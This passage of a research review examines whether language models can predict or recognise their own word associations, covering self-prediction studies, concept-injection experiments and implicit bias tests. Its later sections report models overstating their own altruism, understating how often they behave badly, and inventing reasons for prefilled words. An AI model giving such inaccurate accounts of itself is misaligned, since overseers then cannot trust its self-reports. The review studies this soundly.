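The word-vector programs have a real advantage when the clue-giver and guesser use the same model. The clue-giver can calculate exactly which words the guesser will choose, and these pairs never picked a wrong word. Some of their clues would baffle a person, such as "Deer" for buck, bear and robin.

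These programs also show how similarity can look like self-knowledge. One of them, GloVe, took 5.2 turns when it gave clues to itself and 12.2 when it gave clues to another program, Word2Vec. But it took only 5.4 with a program that combines GloVe's word representations with Word2Vec's.

For the language models, the advantage of matching pairs was only about 0.4 turns. Scores vary widely from game to game, so the standard error of this difference is also about 0.4 turns, treating the games as independent. GPT-4o's clues even worked better for Gemini 1.5 (9.8 turns) than for GPT-4o (10.6 turns).

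Codenames comes closest of all the evidence in this section to testing associations, and it gives little sign that models understand their own associations better than other models do. However, the instructions didn't say that the partner was a copy of the same model, so a clue-giver had no reason to choose clues that only it would understand. The game also rewards caution, because lower scores are better and one forbidden word can more than double the score. The four models tested date from 2024, so current ones might do better.

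### Questions about broader behaviour

A model's advantage in predicting itself mostly disappears in other studies, which ask about the causes of its behaviour or about its habits. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. A trained model is given a claim that such a change makes a difference and answers yes or no.

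To test for privileged access, the researchers trained two versions each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, one on 23,944 claims about the model itself and one on the same number of claims about the other model. They then tested each version on more than 1,300 new claims. Models trained on the other's behaviour did as well as models trained on their own, in both directions. All of them came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and saw only the conversation and the claim. So the trained models may have mostly learned to infer likely causes from a conversation, which any capable model can do.

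This conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which found an own-model advantage with the same two models. That study used a narrower question, which was whether a hint planted in the prompt had affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may need to learn general patterns in its behaviour before it can use any inside information. In that second case, a broader range of questions would require more training.

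The study is weak evidence about word associations because the researchers, when choosing claims to test, tried to filter out behaviour that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character becoming "Anna" instead of "Sarah" after a minor change to the prompt. Word association tests largely measure such arbitrary choices. The researchers report that removing these filters didn't change their main conclusions, but a test of word associations could still turn out differently.

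Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent own-model advantage. They fine-tuned models to estimate how likely a change to a prompt was to change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although an own-model advantage did appear between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Llama may still have had privileged access to its own behaviour. Qwen is the stronger model, and its general ability could outweigh a small advantage from self-prediction, so the comparison has to run in both directions.

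Blandfort and Pawar's control, described earlier, asked models about AI agents in general instead of themselves. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour, compared with 0.24 when they were asked about themselves. The average difference within pairs was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.10. Asking models about themselves therefore brought no detectable benefit, though the general question was not clearly better.

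Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. This comparison is a little unfair because the researchers averaged those answers, which removes some of the random error. A fairer test is whether a single model's predictions fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. They did, but only slightly, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25.

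Models given a record of their past behaviour also showed no special insight into themselves. They predicted their behaviour in other situations with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28.

These results show no advantage for a model predicting itself, but that may not hold for word associations, because how often a model gives in to pressure across many academic subjects is very different from which word it would write next.

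### Why the results disagree

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. Much of the disagreement may arise because the models had to predict different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model works out its answer to a single prompt, its internal processing represents that answer, so fine-tuning can teach the model to report it. But a habit that shows only across many different situations isn't represented in any one pass through the model, so the model would have to learn it as a fact, much as an outsider would.

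This explanation fits most of the results. Binder and colleagues' models had an advantage in predicting their next word or letter, but not in predicting whether they would give in to a user. It fits Song and colleagues' findings less well, since they also tested single words, but those models were neither trained nor asked to report their own preferences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds some indirect support. A model trained to interpret another model's internal states usually does better if it starts as a copy of that model than if it starts as a different one.

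If the explanation is right, a model should be better at predicting its first associate than its whole list. The model computes the probabilities for the first word in a single pass over the request, and a question that repeats the request could lead it to compute something similar. Predicting whether "towel" will appear anywhere in a list of five is harder, because the model would have to consider many possible beginnings, such as "sand, waves" or "sun, ocean", and combine the chances that "towel" follows each one. It might then make a better estimate from common knowledge than by simulating only some of the possible lists.

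Fine-tuning can also alter the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that models fine-tuned on their own records partly described how they used to behave. A model trained to report its associations might likewise start to give different ones. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept a model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged during training, but this did not improve the predictions.

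### Running the comparison on word associations

No study has compared how well models predict one another's association lists. Such a test could use two models of similar ability, with many lists from each for several thousand cues. Researchers would train a separate copy of each model on each set of lists, then test the copies on new cues. If fine-tuning changes a model's associations, they would need to collect new lists from it and train the other model on those, as Binder and colleagues did.

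The test should also include a near-twin of each model, meaning another model that is very similar to it. If the twin predicts the model's associations as well as the model does, the ability is shared by similar models rather than specific to one. The most useful test words are those that the model and its twin list at different rates. There may be few such words, but only they can show whether a model can predict its own associations or just those common to its family.

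Detecting a small advantage would require a large test. With 1,000 test words and accuracies of around 70%, the standard error of the difference between two predictors is about 2 percentage points if their errors are independent. A test of that size would clearly show an advantage as large as the 15 points in Binder and colleagues' experiment, but it could easily miss a 2-point advantage, which may be all that Introspect-Bench found for words.

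## Can a model tell afterwards whether a word was its own?

A model can tell to some extent whether a word was its own. When a researcher puts a random word in Claude's reply and asks whether Claude meant to say it, Claude usually calls it an accident. If the researcher first adds the concept of that word to Claude's internal state, Claude accepts the word as intended more often. Claude therefore seems to check the word against something it computed earlier. Researchers disagree about whether such experiments show introspection.

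The task is self-attribution rather than self-prediction. Within the same conversation, the model sees the word and judges whether it was its own, so it can use stored information that would be gone in a new session.

### The prefilled-word experiment

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude receives the request "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below", followed by a sentence such as "She collected seashells every summer at the beach." This is close to a word association task, with a sentence as the cue. Before Claude can answer, Lindsey prefills its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

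Claude could reread the sentence and work out again what it would have said, or it could check a stored intention. While a model processes a sentence, it is already computing what to say next, and it keeps the intermediate results for later use. If those results point to "seashells" and the reply contains "bread", they don't match. Either method would normally lead Claude to say that "bread" wasn't its own word, so its answer alone doesn't show which one it used. Methods in between are also possible, since a model can use results from any stage of its processing.

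Concept injection helps to tell the methods apart. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its internal activity just before the reply, and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words. A researcher can add this pattern to the model's internal state at a chosen layer, which is one of the successive stages of processing:

new state = original state + α × (concept pattern), where α sets the strength of the injection.

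Lindsey added the pattern while Claude was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared. The text of the conversation stayed the same, so a model that uses only the text should still disown the word. A model that uses its earlier state should accept the word more often, because the added pattern makes that state look as if the model had been about to say "bread".

The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and compared three conditions:

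- no injection
- injection of the prefilled word's concept
- injection of some other random word's concept, to check whether any disturbance at all would make Claude accept the word

In Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept significantly reduced how often the model disowned the word. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle. It was not effective at the layer about two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best in Lindsey's other injection experiments. There was no similar drop when Lindsey injected the concept after the prefilled word, while Claude was processing the question about it, so having "bread" active when the model answers isn't enough to make it accept the word as its own.

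These results are good evidence that Claude uses its earlier internal state, but weaker evidence that this state is an intention to say a particular word. The injection might instead make the sentence seem related to bread, and Claude could then work out afresh that "bread" was a reasonable response. Lindsey also measured whether Claude could still copy the sentence, but that doesn't rule this out, because a model might copy a sentence perfectly and still have different associations with it.

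Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. The smaller effects are hard to interpret because Lindsey reports each model's largest drop across all the layers and strengths tested. With only 50 pairs per combination, the largest of many drops would probably be above zero by chance. All these models are now old, since Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the study in October 2025.

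When Claude accepts a word it didn't choose, it also makes up a reason for choosing it. In one of Lindsey's examples, Claude confidently gave a plausible explanation. In another, Claude first claimed it had meant to say "bread", but backed down because its explanation was so strange. Lindsey didn't count this as disowning the word. Even if a model correctly recognises one of its own associations, it could still invent the reason the word came to mind.

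### What could a stored intention contain?

The model computes a probability for each word, and the program then draws one at random. The model's state just before the word can therefore contain how likely each word was, but not which one the program drew. The term "intention" is misleading here because it suggests that the model has already settled on one word. The random draw also limits how well any model could recognise its own words.

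Suppose that half the replies are genuine and a researcher inserts the other half. The probability that a word w is the model's own is then

P(own | w) = p(w) / (p(w) + q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability that the model would give w and q(w) is the probability that the researcher would insert it.

For example, Mistral-7B answered "beach" with "sand" 49% of the time in the experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues. If the researcher inserts a word picked at random from a list of 50 that includes "sand", q is 2%, and the probability that a reply of "sand" is Mistral's own is 96%. If the researcher instead inserts answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which said "sand" 31% of the time, the probability falls to 61%. If the inserted answers come from other runs of Mistral, the probability is 50% for every word, so even perfect self-knowledge would not help Mistral tell which answers were its own.

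Random words like Lindsey's are therefore an easy case, because the model would almost never have produced them. Anyone who reads the sentence about seashells can tell that "bread" is an unlikely response. All three conditions also used prefilled words, so they don't show how often Claude would wrongly deny that a word was its own.

A stricter test would use words that the model often lists but people rarely do, such as "gull" for "beach" in the earlier example. A model that checks its own probabilities should accept "gull" as its own, while one that relies on common knowledge should be more likely to reject it.

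### Plausible replies instead of random words

Recognition is harder when the inserted reply is plausible. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same preference across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reply and asked the model whether the text was its own.

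Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never classed one of its own replies as an insertion. Its balanced accuracy was therefore only about 55% to 68%. These figures come from a conservative version of the test, in which the model couldn't reason before answering. In the most favourable set-up, it recognised 95% of one type of insertion.

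Models often returned to their usual preference without flagging the inserted text as foreign. The correlation between recognising an insertion and returning to the usual preference was only 0.08 across all models and conditions. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model denied writing the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual one. A single associate such as "towel" has almost no style, so a model judging word associations would lack one of the cues that helped here.

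### Naming the word while copying the sentence

In a companion experiment, Lindsey had Claude write its own answers. While Claude processed a sentence, Lindsey injected the concept of an unrelated word, again using 50 pairs. In separate requests, Lindsey asked Claude which word it thought about when reading the sentence and asked it to repeat the sentence.

Another model scored the first answer by choosing which of ten words it was most closely related to. One of the ten was the injected word, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The copied sentence had to match the original exactly. Every model did well above chance at getting both answers right for the same pair, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

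The result shows that an injected concept can change what a model says it is thinking about without corrupting the sentence it has read. But the word that a line brings to mind is an association, and the injection may have changed that association. The model could answer "bread" because the injection made it the most likely word, without observing anything about itself. Lindsey doesn't find the result particularly surprising, and notes that the Opus models did much worse at the task when "Answer immediately" was removed from the request.

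### How trained assistants recognise their own text

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own writing. According to Lindsey's review, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could, to some extent, distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability to do this, because models picked the answer they considered best.

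Models can also respond differently to their own text when nobody asks them about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured the entropy of each model's next-word probabilities as it processed all the answers. Every model had lower entropy, meaning more confident predictions, on its own answers than on any other model's.

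This difference comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Without that training, Llama 3.1 70B processed the chat version's answers with about the same entropy as other models' answers. The difference was also larger in bigger models, rising from close to zero in those with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.14 and 0.58 bits in those with about 70 billion.

Surprise is part of the explanation. A model's own text consists mostly of words it considered likely, and unsurprising words make it more confident about the next one. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of how surprising the latest word was, and changing that representation changed the model's confidence. A model could therefore react differently to its own text without representing it *as* its own.

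A trained assistant also seems to settle on a topic before it writes the first word. When eight requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" were run 50 times each, the chat model returned to the same topic much more often than the version without assistant training. The chat model was also less confident about the words following a prefilled "Haggis is" when it had been asked to think of a food than when it had been asked to describe haggis.

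The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer one of these requests and report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. To test whether the report depended on a stored intention, they replaced the intermediate results the model had stored while reading the request. For example, they replaced the results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis".

For the five topics on which the model reliably detected short prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% before the swap. After the swap, this fell to 16% for one topic and below 1% for the other four. A swap could also make the model report a prefill when it had chosen the topic itself. This worked for all eight topics, although for three of them it failed when the researchers made the swap at the very start of the answer.

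The swap worked even when it came after the answer, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored results only when it gives its verdict. Swapping only the part of the information that represented surprise or entropy left the verdict unchanged, while swapping the rest had the full effect, so the comparison doesn't rely on the representation of surprise. A model's confidence in its own text and its answer to "was this yours?" may therefore come from separate processes.

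However, the stored results include the request as well as the intention, so the swap changes both. The model then has "Describe haggis" as its request, and an answer about haggis fits. Llama may be comparing the answer with the request instead of with a plan it made earlier. Lindsey's prefilled-word experiment is stronger in this respect, because it adds one concept and leaves the rest of the stored information in place.

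### Detecting a thought without identifying it

Most objections to injection experiments concern another of Lindsey's tests, in which a researcher tells the model that half the trials will contain an injected "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

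Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%. But neither model correctly named more than 14% of the concepts at any layer.

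"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had sensed the injected content even vaguely, their mistakes should have been related to it. In Lindsey's study, a variant of Opus 4 that sometimes raised false alarms also named "apple" and "elephant" most often.

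Correct guesses came later in the replies than wrong ones. On average, Qwen named wrong concepts about 12 words into its reply and right ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. The injection normally continued while the model wrote, so it could keep pushing the model towards the right word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the correct concept much less often.

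Without any injection, Qwen gave "apple" a 97% probability in response to "Name a word", but only about 2% in response to "Name the first word that comes to mind". "Apple" is therefore not simply Qwen's most likely association, and a default guess can depend heavily on how the researcher asks. It would be worth checking whether a model's wrong reports in a word association test repeat the same few words for unrelated cues.

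Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that these models can introspect, because at some layers the models reported injections more often than they gave false answers to comparable questions. The margin wasn't always large. In one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it could feel itself having hands. At many other layers, it reported injections into a different model as often as into itself.

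There is also evidence that models have some information about the content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only during an earlier part of the conversation. The model usually denied noticing anything. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

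With that document, the concepts the researchers recovered from the model carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. Perfect identification would carry 3.17 bits, so the model had partial information. Lederman and Mahowald object that the design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say it.

### Is it only a sensitivity to irregularity?

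Singh and colleagues question whether models in Lindsey's test detect the injection itself. Every trial with an injection is also unusual, so a model could succeed by reporting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt contains lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. A model that specifically detects changes to its internal state should not report an injection in these trials.

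Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials with an obsessive prompt, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. This result is less damaging because the model could only answer "injected thought" or "nothing", and neither describes an obsessive prompt well. But models also failed when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B attributed real injections to injection 40% of the time and to the prompt 38%.

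Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect. They acknowledge that a system could observe its own state without knowing what caused it. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into them.

Detection without any information about content can't explain the result of the prefilled-word experiment, because Claude accepted "bread" more often when the injected concept was "bread" than when it was some other word. Sensitivity to irregularity could explain it, since "bread" is an odd reply to a sentence about seashells and the matching injection makes it less odd. Lindsey suggests much the same mechanism, in which the model checks how likely the word was given its own earlier internal activity.

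Such a check could still give a model a limited form of privileged access. The injected concept changes the model's answer, but someone who reads only the conversation can't see it. However, the check may detect only that a word was unexpected. That would be enough for the model to deny that "bread" was its own word, but not to identify the word it would have given instead.

### The work on mechanisms

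The best reply to the suspicion that injections merely make models say yes is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote. It traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. By default, a group of internal features called gates pushes the model to answer "No". An injected concept activates many other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers returned the gates to their normal level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

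A simple push towards "Yes" doesn't fully explain their other results. If it did, adding the difference between two concepts and adding its reverse should have opposite effects. But in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both led the model to report an injection.

The ability also depends on training. Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection in about 42% of trials whether or not there had been one. In a series of OLMo models, reliable detection appeared only after training that contrasted better answers with worse ones. Models may be able to detect more than they normally report. Adding one trained pattern to Gemma's internal state raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms.

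These findings support parts of both objections. Like Lederman and Mahowald, Macar and colleagues found that detecting a concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. They also describe the detection circuit as a form of anomaly detection, which is compatible with Singh and colleagues' explanation. But they studied only injected thoughts. Claude may use a different circuit to disown a prefilled word, since detecting injected thoughts and disowning prefilled words depended on different layers in Lindsey's experiments.

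## Do stated associations match what indirect measures show?

Models often reject a stereotype when asked about it directly, then reproduce it when they sort words. Several studies have found this gap, but it is weak evidence that models lack information about their own associations. Developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, so a model might have the information and not state it. The direct questions also tend to ask whether a stereotype is true rather than which words the model would put together.

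### Do lists of associates reflect a model's internal states?

Neutral words such as "beach" are the simpler case, because developers have no reason to train models to hide their associations with such words. *From Associations to Activations* compared the answers of eight open models with their hidden states, the numbers that represent a word at each layer of processing. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the study covered 5,000 common English nouns in more than 17.5 million trials.

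Besides the free association task described earlier, with 126 lists of five words per cue, the researchers used a forced-choice task. The model saw a cue with 16 other words and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, each of the other nouns appeared with the cue exactly once.

The researchers compared the answers with the hidden states using representational similarity analysis, which tests whether words that are similar in one set of data are also similar in another. For the answers, they measured the similarity between two cues by cosine similarity, which is 0 if the cues share no responses and 1 if they get the same responses in the same proportions. They calculated the same measure for the hidden states, then correlated the two sets of similarities across pairs of words.

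Three words make three pairs, as in this invented example:

| Pair | Hidden states | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach, sea | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| beach, holiday | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| sea, holiday | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correlation with hidden states | – | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The forced choices follow the hidden states almost perfectly. Free association correlates with them less well because "beach" and "holiday", for example, happen to share no associates and so look as unrelated as "sea" and "holiday". The researchers sampled 500,000 of the roughly 12.5 million pairs that 5,000 words can form.

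In the real data, the average correlation with the hidden states was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, an older set of word representations built from web text, reached 0.20 without using the models. The average of the other models' hidden states correlated at 0.74 with a given model's hidden states, so the models share most of this internal structure.

The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to how few different words free association produces. Both tasks produced about 630 responses per cue, but the free associations contained only 22 different words on average, while the forced choices contained up to 626 because no candidate came up twice. Many pairs of cues therefore share few or no free associates, which makes it hard to tell distantly related cues from unrelated ones.

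The prompts' wording may also have contributed. The forced-choice prompt asked for words "most similar or closely related" to the cue, while the other prompt asked for associations. Some strong associates, such as "leash" for "dog", aren't similar to the cue.

A list of five associates therefore reveals a model's strongest associations but very little about the rest. If neither "crab" nor "volcano" ever appears in a model's lists for "beach", the lists can't show which is the closer associate, but asking the model to choose between the two can.

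Neither task required a model to describe itself, so the low correlation for free association doesn't mean that models can't report their associations. A model could also predict its lists perfectly even if those lists matched its hidden states poorly, because self-prediction is about the model's output.

The data suggest that each model has distinctive associations that it could report. A simple classifier identified which of the eight models had produced a cue's free associates 58.7% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, using only how similar those associates were to the associates of other cues. With forced choices, it was right 99.96% of the time.

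### The LLM Word Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure associations that people may be unable or unwilling to report. Participants sort words with two keys, each assigned to two categories. If someone sorts faster when "women" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career", psychologists count this as an association between women and family. They still disagree about what the test measures. Apsel and Jones (2026) note in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that IAT results correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report.

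Language models have no comparable reaction times. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured choices instead. Their LLM Word Association Test differs from free association in that the prompt supplies all the words and the model only sorts them. A typical prompt would be:

"Here is a list of words. For each word, pick either girl or boy and write it after the word. The words are physics, arts, history, engineering, music…"

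In one example with seven science words and seven humanities words, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five humanities words and two science words, and "boy" after the rest. The score is

bias = (humanities words as a share of the "girl" words) + (science words as a share of the "boy" words) − 1,

which here gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means that every choice goes against it.

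Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found consistent bias for 19 of the stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more bias. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", which gave a bias score of 1.

The same model looked unbiased on direct tests. On a standard set of ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't have enough information 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but it tended to choose Ben over Julia to lead a workshop on management. Similarly, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed significant bias in 1 of 12 cases when asked directly and 11 of 12 when it played characters making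 decisions.

GPT-4's word choices also helped predict its decisions. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single prompt, so its word pairs could have influenced its decision.

A high score may also mean only that the model knows the stereotype. The prompt gives no basis for sorting the words, and the stereotype is the most obvious link between the words and the labels. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT a similar list with the names Sara and John. ChatGPT assigned all the family words to Sara and all the career words to John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes, and that the right answer depended on criteria the prompt hadn't specified.

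When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, it mostly failed to find any. GPT-4 did this check in the same conversation as the responses, so the result isn't evidence of self-prediction. Asking for the check also hints that something is wrong.

### Not knowing, not saying and not noticing

A model could sincerely disagree that women are worse at science and still correctly predict that it would write "boy" after "physics", because disagreeing expresses an opinion about women, not a prediction about its own word choices. Bai and colleagues compared the models' word choices with their opinions, so the results don't show whether the models could have predicted those choices.

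*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the indirect and stated tests more similar. Six models filled the gaps in sentences such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" with two names from a list of ten. They also rated their agreement with the stereotyped version of the sentence, with words such as "men" and "women" in the gaps. For gender and careers, GPT-4o completed the sentence in the stereotyped way in 81% of trials but agreed with it in only 14%. For race, the figures were 37% and 1%.

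These pairs of figures exaggerate the gap. Five of the ten names came from each group, so a model choosing names at random would produce the stereotype about 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), whereas a model can easily agree with the sentence 0% of the time. GPT-4o's 37% for race is not far above chance. In the rating task, the model is also still giving an opinion about the sentence.

Zhao and colleagues found evidence that training affects what models say more than what they associate. After they trained two small Llama models on human preferences for harmless answers, the models' agreement with stereotypes fell almost to zero, but the share of stereotyped completions stayed roughly the same.

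Another possibility is that the model doesn't treat the indirect task as being about a social group at all. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after assistant training, using the words "black" and "white" with negative words, words about guilt and names of weapons:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a statement linking "black" to the negative side | 49.6% | 8.1% |
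| Links "black" to the negative side when pairing words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score about 50% on the second row, so training made the model look better on the direct test and worse on the indirect one. But when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model scored only 38.5% on the pairing task. It seems to have treated the original words as colours, which would not trigger its training against racial stereotypes.

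Experiments on the smaller Llama 3 8B support this explanation. Sun and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, and the trained model favoured "colour". Inserting a representation of the words as races into the pairing task reduced biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. For ambiguous words like these, a model can give different answers to the two tests without hiding anything. The explanation works less well for "girl" and "boy", which have no second meaning of this kind.

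Apsel and Jones looked for the effect of training by giving models the Word Association Test with and without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average bias of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18 but hardly changed that of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 0.41. Other differences between those two models could contribute to the gap.

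They then repeated the test with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words. "Cause" often comes before words such as "damage", and "restore" before words such as "peace". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, it lets some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in training, which fits the idea that they have stereotyped associations but avoid expressing them.

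Stated and indirect measures can also differ for neutral words, where there is nothing to hide. When asked directly, the models rated the two groups of words as about equally pleasant, but when they had to pair the words, they tended to put "restore" and similar words with pleasant ones. The ratings compared only four words with four others, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Also, when a model rates "restore", it isn't predicting how it would pair the word.

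When an instruction makes a model's answers fairer, it can also change the model's internal associations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, gave four small models descriptions of people that differed in traits such as race, age and religion. They measured how pleasant the word "person" was in the model's internal representation after each description. An instruction to avoid stereotypes changed the answers and also reduced the variation in pleasantness between descriptions by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model, although it strengthened the bias for some groups.

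### Do models overstate their altruism?

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk*, compared associations, self-reports and choices in 24 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models did three tasks:

- sort 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" and "other-interest"
- choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios, such as keeping $100 or donating it
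- rate their own altruism on 15 items, using a scale from 1 to 7

The results were only weakly related across models:

| Measures | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Associations and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Associations and self-report | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-report and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only 24 models the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The association scores also had little room to vary, since they averaged 0.87 out of 1 and 42% of the models scored above 0.9.

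The association task is called an IAT but mostly tests vocabulary, since any model that knows what "selfless" and "selfish" mean can sort them correctly. Andric acknowledges that the scores reflect explicit knowledge of meanings rather than unconscious attitudes. The weak correlation between scores and choices therefore shows that knowing what altruism means doesn't predict altruistic choices, and is little evidence about hidden associations.

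The models also seemed to overstate their altruism. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, but they chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time. The self-rating was more than five percentage points too high for 18 of the 24 models. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and altruistic choices 56% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B rated itself at 45% but chose altruistically 62% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that models understate how often they will behave badly.

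The size of the overstatement is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an average self-rating of 5.65 on the seven-point scale, converted so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. A self-rating of 5.65 is not a prediction that the model would choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Also, the models rated themselves on the scale, but in the scenarios they were asked to advise a friend.

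If training rewards models for describing themselves as kind, it could produce the same gap without any lack of self-knowledge. A fairer test would be to have each model predict its choices in the same 17 scenarios.

### Separating refusals from mistakes

Another problem is that some IAT-style tests count refusals as mistakes. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) propose a solution in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. Their test is closer to the human IAT than Bai and colleagues' is, because every word has a correct answer. For "salary", the model might choose between "male + career" and "female + family", and the first is correct because salary belongs with career. The other half of the trials swap the genders, so the correct answer becomes "female + career". If a model makes more mistakes when the pairings go against the stereotype,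 its associations are interfering with the task.

Counting refusals as mistakes can create the appearance of interference. Suppose a model answers all 100 trials with stereotyped pairings and gets 90 right. It refuses 10 of the 100 trials with reversed pairings and gets 81 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy on the trials it answers is 90% for both kinds of pairing, but if refusals count as mistakes, its accuracy on reversed pairings is only 81%.

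Cohen and Kincaid therefore estimate two probabilities separately. The first is the probability that the model gives a valid answer. The second is the probability that a valid answer is correct, which they use to calculate

interference = P(correct | valid, stereotyped pairing) − P(correct | valid, reversed pairing).

They tested three models, with 80 words in each half of each test. The table shows interference in percentage points, with 95% credible intervals:

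| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) |

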